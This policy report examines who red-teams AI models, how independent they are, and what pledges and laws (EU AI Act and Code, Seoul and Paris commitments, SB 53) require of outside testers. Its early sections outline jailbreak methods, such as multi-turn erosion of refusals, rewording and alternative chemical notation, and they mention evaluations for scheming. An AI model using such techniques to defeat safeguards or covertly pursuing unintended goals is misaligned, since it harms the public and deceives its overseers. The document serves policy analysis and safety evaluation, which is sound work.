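# External and independent red-teaming in AI policy: who tests, on what terms, and how much it proves

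## What do "external" and "independent" mean in red-teaming?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it can fail or be misused. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces the term to the military and cybersecurity, and companies and regulators have since adopted it for artificial intelligence. The usual target is a general-purpose model, which can perform many different tasks. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which other businesses build into their own products.

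Developers often report that outsiders red-teamed a model before its release, and they describe these outsiders as "external", "independent" or both. An external tester is one the developer does not employ. An independent tester is an external tester whose selection, pay, methods and findings the developer does not control. Independence comes in degrees, because a developer can control some of these but not others.

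### Safeguards, jailbreaks and other kinds of test

A model that can tutor a chemistry student may also be able to help someone make a nerve agent. Developers try to prevent this with safeguards. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines safeguards as technical interventions that stop users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns of use.

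A jailbreak is one or more inputs that make a model give help its safeguards should prevent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes several methods in its August 2025 report on third-party assessments. An attacker can spread a request over a long conversation that gradually weakens the model's refusals, reword a request the model has learned to refuse, or write a chemical compound in an alternative notation. Many jailbreaks work on only a few requests. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats the safeguards across most requests in a prohibited area. It is much more serious because an attacker can reuse it instead of starting again with each question.

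Red-teaming differs from a benchmark, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks. If a model refuses 990 of a benchmark's 1,000 dangerous questions, it scores 99%, and anyone can compare that with another model's score on the same questions. But an attacker has no reason to stick to those questions. A red-teamer who meets a refusal rewords the question and tries again, so each attempt depends on how the model answered the one before. The result is a set of failures the tester found, and its size depends heavily on the tester's skill, time and access. The Network's guide to automated evaluation excludes red-team testing, though it acknowledges that testers can automate some of it.

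The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with standards, policies or procedures. Unlike a red-teamer, an auditor could do this without ever prompting the model, for example by reading the company's red-team reports. A company can pass an audit because its own policy requires little. Even when a developer has followed every procedure, a red team can still break its model.

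### Official definitions

The best-known government definition comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Section 3(d) defined AI red-teaming as organised testing for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and "in collaboration with developers of AI". It said that dedicated "red teams" using adversarial methods "most often" did this testing, but it did not specify who should be on them, so a team made up entirely of the developer's own staff would have qualified. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* noted that security professionals usually use "red-teaming" to mean imitating a real attacker, whereas the order's wording did not strictly require an adversarial attack.

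Much of that wording reappears in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2024 as a companion to its general framework of January 2023. The profile again describes testers as working in collaboration with developers, and it places red-teaming under "structured public feedback", alongside focus groups and field tests. NIST distinguishes exercises by members of the general public, by experts, by a combination of the two, and by people working together with generative AI, and it recommends teams with varied backgrounds and knowledge of the field in question. These categories sort testers by what they know, so a biologist on the developer's payroll and a university biologist with no ties to the company fall into the same class.

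The international definitions are no stricter on this point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "dedicated individuals or teams" searching for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. The Network, whose guide is for third-party evaluators, describes red-team testing as adversarial probing but doesn't specify who does it. So a company that reports red-teaming without calling it external or independent has not claimed that anyone outside the company took part. It may not have claimed much about the method either. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) surveyed real cases and had to ask what working definition and criterion of success the exercises used, relying only on what the companies had disclosed.

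The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, is more exact. Its safety and security chapter, written for the few developers of the most advanced models, has a glossary that sets two conditions for an evaluator or other party to count as "independent external". The person or body must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, its subsidiaries or its associates. It must also be free from the developer's control in reaching conclusions or making recommendations, and the Code lists contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies as ways to ensure this.

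A company can fail this test, but the definition leaves room for argument. The glossary does not specify when a fee becomes financial dependence. The definition also does not exclude evaluators picked by the developer, and under the same chapter, developers are expected to appoint their independent external evaluators themselves. Finally, the definition covers an evaluator's freedom to reach a conclusion but does not mention the freedom to publish it.

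The Frontier Model Forum uses "independent" in a weaker sense. In its report, the word mostly means that an assessor chooses its own techniques and does not simply repeat the developer's tests. The Forum accepts that a developer's own employees can carry out such an assessment if they are sufficiently separate from the teams that did the original work. Using a different method makes sense because it can expose errors that repeating the same tests would reproduce. But a tester can then be "independent" in the Forum's sense without being external, while an external tester may still not meet the EU's definition of independence.

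### Who the outside testers are

In a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, gave the simple case for outside testers: at present "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside testers can have very different relationships with the company they test.

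Hired experts are the external testers closest to the developer. A developer without enough biologists or offensive-security specialists brings some in for a period of intensive testing. The Frontier Model Forum calls this supplementation and says its purpose is to extend the internal team, with tests designed for internal use. Such experts are formally external but work much like temporary staff.

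Evaluation organisations have their own staff and methods and test models under an agreement with the developer, with or without a fee. The Forum's examples are METR, which measures how far models can carry out AI research by themselves, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Bounty participants respond to a developer's open or semi-open offer to pay for successful attacks. The practice comes from software security, where companies have long paid strangers to find bugs. Members of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that works on bug bounties and good-faith security research, now also red-team AI systems. In an open programme, participants select themselves, but the developer still writes the rules on which attacks count and how much each one earns.

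Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian AI Safety Institute are publicly funded, which removes the commercial tie but does not guarantee that the public learns the results. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes President Trump's 2026 executive order as calling for a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. Outsiders could learn very little from such testing even if it were wholly independent of the developer.

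Uninvited researchers have the fewest ties to the developer. They test a released model through the same interface as any customer, and the developer does not select them, pay them or set their topics. They get no help from the developer, which may suspend their accounts or sue them. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to do either when researchers act in good faith and within stated rules.

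### Six conditions of independence

Knowing which of these groups a tester belongs to settles less than one might hope, because the terms vary from one agreement to the next. Six questions about the terms are more informative:

- Selection: who picks the tester, and can the developer turn down one it finds awkward?
- Payment: who pays, how much of the tester's income comes from that source, and does the fee or the next contract depend on the result?
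- Access: which versions of the model, and which of its internals, can the tester examine?
- Time: how long does the tester have, and is there enough left before release to act on what turns up?
- Control of scope: who decides which risks and which safeguards the tester may attack?
- Control of publication: who decides what the public reads, and when?

Payment complicates independence because someone has to fund the assessors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropy has filled the funding gap so far but is too small and unpredictable to sustain the field, and proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund. The money would still come from the industry, but an assessor's income would no longer depend on the one company whose model it was testing.

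Access ranges from black-box, where testers see only the model's inputs and outputs, to white-box, where they can examine its internals, including the weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves). The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, argued in comments on draft EU rules that evaluators cannot detect some systemic risks through the ordinary interface alone and need access to weights and infrastructure. The EU Code gives a rare figure for testing time, stating that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

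Access and time differ from the other four conditions in that a lack of either makes a tester weak rather than biased. They belong on the list because the developer usually grants them, so it can limit what a tester discovers even if it has no influence over the tester's opinions.

Full independence would be least desirable in decisions about publication, because publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous. The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators maximise transparency by default. The UK AI Security Institute, in its summary of the piece, stresses the exception for sensitive details such as jailbreak methods and data on chemical or biological hazards. Someone must therefore withhold some material, and it matters whether that is the company whose product the material embarrasses.

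### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model in two weeks and hires an outside firm to red-team it. The firm has black-box access for one week, Monday to Friday. The developer chooses two topics, chemical weapons and self-harm, and has a contractual right to approve the report.

By Thursday the testers have found one phrasing that gets the model to produce part of a dangerous synthesis, and they suspect a longer conversation would produce the rest. One of them notices that the model writes working malware with little persuasion, although cyberattacks are not on the list. The firm puts all of this in its draft. The developer blocks the phrasing. It then cuts the passage on malware as out of scope and the passage on longer conversations as speculative. It announces that external red-teamers found one weakness, which it has fixed.

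The announcement's count is wrong, because the testers also found and reported the malware problem. It correctly calls them external, which only means that they are not the developer's employees. But they fall short of independence, most clearly on scope and publication. The developer chose the topics, which gave it its reason for cutting the malware finding, and its right of approval allowed it to do so. The developer also selected the firm, which may want to be selected again. How much the payment matters depends on how many clients the firm has, which the announcement doesn't state. A firm with only two clients probably can't risk offending one, as a firm with fifty could.

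The limits on access and time weakened the test, even though no one distorted a conclusion. The testers had five working days, a quarter of the Code's figure. They had only black-box access and no version of the model without safeguards, so they could not tell whether the synthesis broke off because a filter had caught it or because the model lacked knowledge of the remaining steps. A better attack might defeat a filter, whereas missing knowledge would be a limit on what the model can do, so a decision to release should depend on which it was.

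The firm does fairly well by the Frontier Model Forum's idea of independent method, because it devised its own attacks within its two topics. It would probably fail the EU definition, though the developer could argue that the firm reached its conclusions freely and lost only the right to publish them.

The week of testing was still useful. The phrasing the testers found was a real flaw, regardless of who paid them to look for it, and the model is a little safer now that it's fixed. But under these terms, readers can't safely assume that the testers found no flaws beyond those in the announcement. Changing one clause in the contract would have let readers learn about the malware, even with the same fee, topics and five days. The clause could have allowed the firm to publish its own report after a fixed delay for repairs, withholding only the working attack details.

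## Which commitments and laws call for outside testers, and how firmly?

Whether a developer has to bring in outside testers depends on what it has signed and where it sells its models. None of the commitments and laws compared below makes outside red-teaming an unconditional legal duty. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest, but signing it is voluntary and it contains two exemptions.

Four of the instruments are voluntary pledges or guidance. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight promises that the Biden administration obtained from leading companies in July 2023. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* followed that October. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made further promises, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*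 (2024). The newest pledge is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, which Government.nl published in full as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The EU's AI Act is binding law. Its most relevant provision is *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). *Recital 114* (European Commission) helps to interpret that article, and Annex XI adds a duty to keep records. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) offers developers a way to show that they comply. In the United States, the main texts are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and an executive order of June 2026.

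| Instrument | What it asks about outside testers | Legal force | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | "Internal and external red-teaming" | Voluntary, until regulation takes over | Only models beyond the "current industry frontier" |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | "Internal and independent external testing measures", with red-teaming as an example | Voluntary guidance | In proportion to the risks |
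| Seoul commitments, 2024 (text from AGORA) | External red-teaming as a best practice; risk assessments "should also consider" outside results | Voluntary | "As appropriate" |
| AI Act, Article 55 (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu) | Adversarial testing, with no mention of who does it | Binding since August 2025 | Only models with systemic risk |
| AI Act, recital 114 (text from the European Commission) | "Internal or independent external testing" | Aid to interpretation | "As appropriate" |
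| AI Act, Annex XI | A description of "internal and/or external" adversarial testing | Binding duty to document | "Where applicable" |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 (Samwald and colleagues) | Independent external evaluations in addition to internal ones | Voluntary, but an accepted way to show compliance with the Act | A similarly safe model; a failed search for evaluators |
| California SB 53 | A published account of how the developer approaches the use of third parties | Binding since January 2026 | No duty to use them |
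| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Disclosure along Californian lines | Binding from January 2027 | No duty to use them |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Government access up to 30 days before release | Voluntary framework | Disclaims any licensing requirement |
| Paris Call, 2026 (text from Government.nl) | "Support" for evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | Voluntary | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |

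### How small words change the duty

Suppose a company releases the most capable model on the market after testing by its own staff alone. If the company made the White House promise, it has broken that promise, which covers both "internal and external" testing. Recital 114 of the EU AI Act uses "or" instead of "and", so internal testing alone is one of the two options it describes. Annex XI uses "and/or" and concerns only the technical file that developers must keep, so a company without outside testers would have less to put in the file.

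"As appropriate" leaves the decision to whoever applies the text, which in practice means the developer first. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the Paris Call defines the phrase or appoints anyone to settle disagreements about it. The EU Code also uses "appropriate" often, but its glossary defines the word as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Signatories also report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Its officials can challenge a developer's reading, which makes the qualifier much less useful as a way around a commitment.

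The word "consider" weakens a duty in a different way. Under the first numbered paragraph of the Seoul text, risk assessments should consider the results of outside evaluations as appropriate. If a company commissions no outside evaluation and nobody else carries one out, it has no results to consider. A company that does receive a damning report can consider it carefully and still release the model without breaching that sentence of the text. Another paragraph does bar release when a company can't keep risks below its own thresholds, but the company sets those thresholds and judges whether the model has crossed them.

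### The voluntary pledges

The White House text is the plainest of the four on red-teaming. Companies promised to develop a detailed testing regime, "including drawing on independent domain experts", for all major public releases within the text's scope. They also promised to publish the results of adversarial testing and to give significant attention to dangers including biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The text does not define "independent". An Associated Press report, published by PBS as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), noted that the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

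The scope clause is ambiguous. It covers models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", and names GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among its reference points. If "current" means July 2023, the promise covers nearly every flagship model released since. If the frontier moves with the market, the promise doesn't cover a new model that comes a close second to a rival's. The named models favour the first reading, but the text is not conclusive.

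The document is also unclear about when the promises end. Companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but the document does not specify whose regulations. A company could argue that the EU's rules or California's have already replaced the promises. Neither set of rules requires external red-teaming outright, so the company would then have a looser legal duty in place of a firm voluntary promise.

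The Hiroshima code has stronger wording, since it calls for testing that is both "independent" and "external". It also calls for testing at several points in a model's life, particularly before release, and for publication of red-team results. But it is government guidance that developers may choose whether to endorse. Its actions should be proportionate to the risks, and jurisdictions may implement them differently. It mentions red-teaming only as one example of a method, so a company could follow the code with outside testers who ran only benchmarks.

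At the G7 governments' request, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does much of the G7's technical work, piloted a way to monitor voluntary use of the code, as the British government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) describes. The pilot led to a reporting framework, which was updated in May 2026. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the G7 leaders' own texts that summer did not mention the Hiroshima process. Public reports can embarrass a company that leaves the section on outside testing blank, but only if governments and journalists still read them.

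The Seoul commitments promise outside testing more firmly in their opening paragraphs than in the numbered paragraphs that set out detailed procedures. In the opening, signatories affirm that they will implement current best practices, the first of which is "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats. The numbered paragraphs call only for companies to consider outside results. Under the last of them, each company is to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing its models, so a company could comply by explaining that none of them do. Companies may also change how they meet the numbered paragraphs as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly, but this does not apply to the opening promise on red-teaming. Anyone accusing a signatory of neglecting outside testers would therefore do better to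 rely on the opening.

The Seoul text's main strength is the range of companies that signed it. Few developers would have signed a stricter document alongside such a varied group. The first sixteen signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with China's Zhipu.ai, the UAE's G42 and South Korea's Naver. The British government's page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more organisations had signed by February 2025.

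### What the Paris Call added

Announcing the Paris Call, President Macron listed better independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models among its priorities, according to a statement quoted in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). One passage of the declaration comes close to that. In it, all the signatories together commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation".

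The passage addressed to developers is much weaker. They commit to "support" evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, where appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements. "Appropriate" qualifies the commitment twice, but the reference to existing practices may matter more, because a company could cite it as grounds for changing nothing. If a company already gives outsiders a week with a model, the declaration hardly obliges it to offer more time.

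The developers' passage mentions red-teaming only as "rigorous internal red-teaming", one of several practices they recognise as important. Elsewhere the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include red-teaming protocols. That might help outside testers compare methods, but it doesn't give them access to a model. Unlike the White House wording of three years earlier, the Paris developers' pledge includes the words "qualified independent" but doesn't promise that external red-teaming will take place.

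The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments, ten companies and four civil-society bodies, and left the statement open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's version of 10 November lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI are on both lists. The wording also differs slightly, with "verification" among the urgent priorities in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) but not in the Canadian version.

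Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the talks. She also reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration was weak. That seems right for outside testing, since the text sets no penalty or minimum amount of testing and lets the developer judge when evaluation is appropriate.

### From Article 55 to the EU Code

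Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". This is very close to red-teaming, but the Act doesn't require anyone from outside to do it. Systemic risk means risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the economy or society. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

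Recital 114 offers external testing only as one of two options, describing adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A recital explains the purpose of an EU law and can guide how a court reads it, but it creates no duties of its own. A developer that had relied solely on its own staff could quote the recital in its defence. The Commission could answer that internal testing was not appropriate for such a dangerous model, and the dispute would then depend on how dangerous the model was.

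Annex XI requires developers of these models to include in their technical documentation, where applicable, a detailed description of the measures they took for internal and/or external adversarial testing. Officials can therefore learn whether outsiders took part, but the annex doesn't require developers to use outside testers.

The Code of Practice turns the option of external testing into an expectation. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories "will ensure" that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations "in addition to internal model evaluations". These evaluations are part of the full risk assessment that signatories complete before placing a model on the market, so a report commissioned after release wouldn't satisfy the Code unless an exemption applied. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement so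 far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

An earlier draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and gave the AI Office as an example of a tester, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. In the final text, the AI Office reads reports instead of testing, and the developer appoints the evaluators.

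Even the final wording requires only outside "model evaluations", not red-teaming specifically. The Code lists red-teaming as one method among several, alongside question sets, benchmarks and simulations. Appendix 3.3 separately requires evaluations to test how well safeguards withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, to the extent that the developer's judgement of the risk relies on those safeguards. Since the outside evaluations must follow the whole of Appendix 3, the natural reading is that outsiders should attack the safeguards whenever the case for release depends on them. But the Code does not divide the work between inside and outside teams, so a signatory could have its own staff do the jailbreaking, give the outsiders a set of biology questions, and argue that together they had covered everything.

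### The exemption for a similarly safe model

A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with what the Code calls a safe reference model. The comparison applies to each risk separately, so a model might be exempt for chemical and biological weapons but still need outside evaluators for cyberattacks.

The new model has to meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. And there must be no known difference in design, capabilities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, nor any other reasonable ground for thinking the risk has grown. Where information is poor, the developer is supposed to allow a wide safety margin.

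This makes sense for a cheaper, smaller version of a model that outsiders have already examined, because testing every minor release from scratch would use up the time of the few available evaluators. It should be hard to invoke for a new flagship, because companies build flagships to outscore their predecessors, and better scores on the relevant benchmarks would normally disqualify the new model.

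The exemption's weak point is what it requires of the reference model. That model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment, in which case the AI Office must have received the report. The developer must also know the model in detail, which the Code assumes for the company's own models, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A model from early 2025 can meet these conditions even if no outsider ever tested it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the exemption as covering a model "already proven comparably safe", which is too generous, because the only safety condition for an older model is that it has no known problems.

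Exemptions can also be chained, because a model excused from outside evaluation can complete the rest of its risk assessment and become the reference for the next model. The Code lets developers disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk, and it does not limit how many times they may do so, so many small gains could add up to a large one. The safeguard is the general requirement that there be no reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased, which depends on an official comparing the latest model with the first. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped.

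### The exemption for a failed search

The other exemption applies when a signatory cannot appoint qualified evaluators despite searching early and promptly notifying those it has identified. The Code lists a public call that stays open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate effort. Qualified evaluators need expertise in the risk and in model evaluation. They must also handle information securely and agree to protect any commercial secrets they will see.

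The exception is reasonable because very few people can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and without it a shortage of evaluators could block releases indefinitely. But the wording leaves unclear whether a company has failed to appoint anyone "despite" its efforts if three qualified firms apply and all reject its fee or confidentiality terms. The Code sets no minimum terms for the search, although its separate rules on access, information and time should rule out an offer that no serious evaluator could accept.

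A failed search for outside testers also doesn't stop the release. The signatory still decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, though it must take the extra uncertainty into account. A cautious company might delay the model or strengthen its safeguards, but another could record the uncertainty and release the model anyway.

A developer that uses either exemption has to justify relying on it in the report it sends to the AI Office. This is the main check on both exemptions because it gives officials a written claim to examine, such as the benchmark scores of two models or the dates of a public call. The voluntary pledges don't provide officials with such a claim.

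### Who has signed, and what the EU can enforce

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not listed. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' outside testing with the Code. Four of the eight have accepted the safety chapter, while Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have not.

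Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act applies to everyone who places such a model on the EU market. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, and signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that hasn't signed must convince the Commission by other means. It could argue from Article 55 and recital 114 that thorough internal red-teaming is enough. Signatories have given up that argument, and so have accepted a duty that the law might not impose on their competitors.

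The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines apply to breaches of the Act, and the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. By the same logic, a signatory that skipped its outside evaluation would not automatically break the law, though it would lose its easiest defence.

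Article 92 is the one provision in the Act that allows testing by outsiders whom the developer did not choose. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the developer's information is insufficient or when there are systemic risks to investigate, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. A developer that refuses access risks a fine. This is the firmest provision on outside testing among the instruments here, but it is an investigative power for particular cases, and most releases will never be subject to it.

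### The American states: disclosure in place of audits

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing, among other safety matters, its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of measures against them. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

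A company could apparently satisfy both provisions by writing that it uses no third parties. The law relies partly on most companies' reluctance to publish such a statement. It also requires developers to comply with the framework they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company writes that outside experts will red-team every major model, that promise becomes enforceable in California. The drawback is that this encourages companies to write vague frameworks, because precise ones expose them to much more legal risk.

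New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's SB 53 more closely. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, it approaches outside testing through disclosure.

Legislators in both states had considered going further. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. A version of SB 53 from the summer of 2025 required annual audits starting in 2030, and an early draft of the RAISE Act required them too. Neither bill still had the requirement when it passed. The audits would have checked whether developers followed their own safety plans, so restoring them would not by itself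 have required any adversarial testing. But an auditor could have checked whether the outside tests described in a company's published framework had taken place, and the laws as passed give no independent person that job.

### Federal access before release

At the federal level, by contrast, President Trump's June 2026 executive order, which also called for the classified benchmarking mentioned earlier, called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is the maximum, so access for a single day would fit the description.

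The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but events soon made it harder to see as voluntary. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. A company that has watched a competitor lose its best products for more than two weeks has a strong reason to grant access when officials ask for it.

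This may be the strongest pressure any developer now faces to let outsiders examine a model before release, but it is also the hardest to assess. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework. Without that information, the public cannot tell whether government testers try to break a model's safeguards or only measure what it can do, so a company's statement that the government tested its model would be nearly impossible to interpret.

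### Have companies kept their promises?

The most systematic evidence comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), in which Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and used it to score the public disclosures of the 16 companies that had made them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 scored zero.

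Those figures measure what companies disclosed. A firm with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero on securing model weights, and one that hired outside red-teamers without mentioning them would also lose marks. The low average therefore shows that outsiders couldn't confirm that companies had kept their promises, not that companies broke half of them. That lack of confirmation is still a serious defect in a promise meant to earn public trust. The paper recommends that future commitments come with disclosures that others can verify.

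Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a dispute over whether the company had kept its Seoul commitments. Google made the model available to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card, the customary summary of a model's design and testing, only weeks later. In August, *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking those commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other third-party testers.

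The critics had a good case on the purpose of the commitments. Signatories had promised public transparency about how they assess risks, and explaining outsiders' part in those assessments is of little use to people who have already been using the model for weeks. Calling a release experimental does not make it less available to someone who wants to misuse it. Google's position was stronger on the wording. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publication, do not define deployment, and ask for outside results only "as appropriate". They also give nobody the authority to rule on a complaint, so the procedure went no further than the parliamentarians publishing their accusation and Google publishing its denial.

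## Who chooses and pays the testers, and how are conflicts of interest handled?

Most of the promises and laws described so far let the developer choose its outside testers. The developer may also pay them, and it decides whether to invite them back. Honest testers can do good work under this arrangement, but it gives them reasons to go easy on the model. Conflict-of-interest rules try to remove those incentives or, failing that, disclose them to readers.

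### Four ways to pick a tester

The EU's Code of Practice relies on developers to appoint the testers who examine a model before its release. This is practical because the developer knows which risks its model is likely to pose, and it can sign a contract months ahead so that testing starts as soon as the model is ready. But the arrangement can favour firms whose reports cause little trouble, which can distort the record even when every report is true. Suppose five honest firms differ in how persistent they are, and a company keeps rehiring whichever found the fewest jailbreaks. Together, the reports it publishes will make its models look safer than they are.

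Open application lets testers put themselves forward. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code, uses this method once a model is on the market. Signatories are to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the model and publish suitable criteria for judging applications. The developer still judges the applications, but a rejected applicant can compare its record with the criteria and object, whereas a firm the developer never contacts has no decision to contest. The main weakness is that these testers start work after the model is already available to anyone who wants to misuse it.

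A regulator can also appoint the testers, as the Commission may do under Article 92 of the AI Act. The developer then has no say beyond a right to object, and it isn't the testers' client. This arrangement suits an investigation better than a routine release, since officials need legal grounds to begin.

Finally, a government can employ testers directly, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute. These testers don't depend on winning the next contract. But the institute needs the developer to hand over the model before release, and where no law requires that, the developer in effect chooses whether the institute tests it.

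### What the Code requires of evaluators

The Code deals with qualification and independence separately. The chapter also gives indicative qualifications for members of any evaluation team, inside or outside the company, such as a doctorate or equivalent experience relevant to the risk, three years' work in a directly relevant field, or experience designing a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used.

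These criteria are better at identifying good scientists than good attackers. Someone who has broken the safeguards of six commercial models but has no degree or publications might qualify through "equivalent research or engineering experience", but a cautious developer could easily choose the applicant with the doctorate. The criteria also don't cover financial independence. A firm of well-published biologists could meet all of them while earning most of its income from one developer.

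The glossary's definition of "independent external" is meant to deal with that firm, but it doesn't specify when fees make a tester dependent on a client. A firm that gets 60% of its revenue from one client would find it hard to argue that it qualifies, but the answer is much less clear at 15%.

The developer can also exclude testers for reasons unrelated to either test. Evaluators' access is subject to the Code's security provisions, under which signatories run background checks on contractors who might obtain unreleased model weights. The checks make sense because stolen weights can't be recovered. But the company running them is the one whose model the applicant would try to break, and the Code provides no appeal.

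The AI Office is now trying to make evaluators' independence measurable. Experts from 19 organisations met European Commission staff online on 15 July 2026 to discuss a system for scoring evaluators, including on their financial and management independence, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The report, published that October, describes evaluators as free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational "influence". This is stricter than the Code's "dependence", because a fee could still influence what a firm writes even if the firm doesn't need it to stay in business. The AI Office calls these its current views and may change them. The *Position Statement* from the think tank interface had recommended going further, with a formal accreditation scheme.

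### The Commission's power to appoint its own experts

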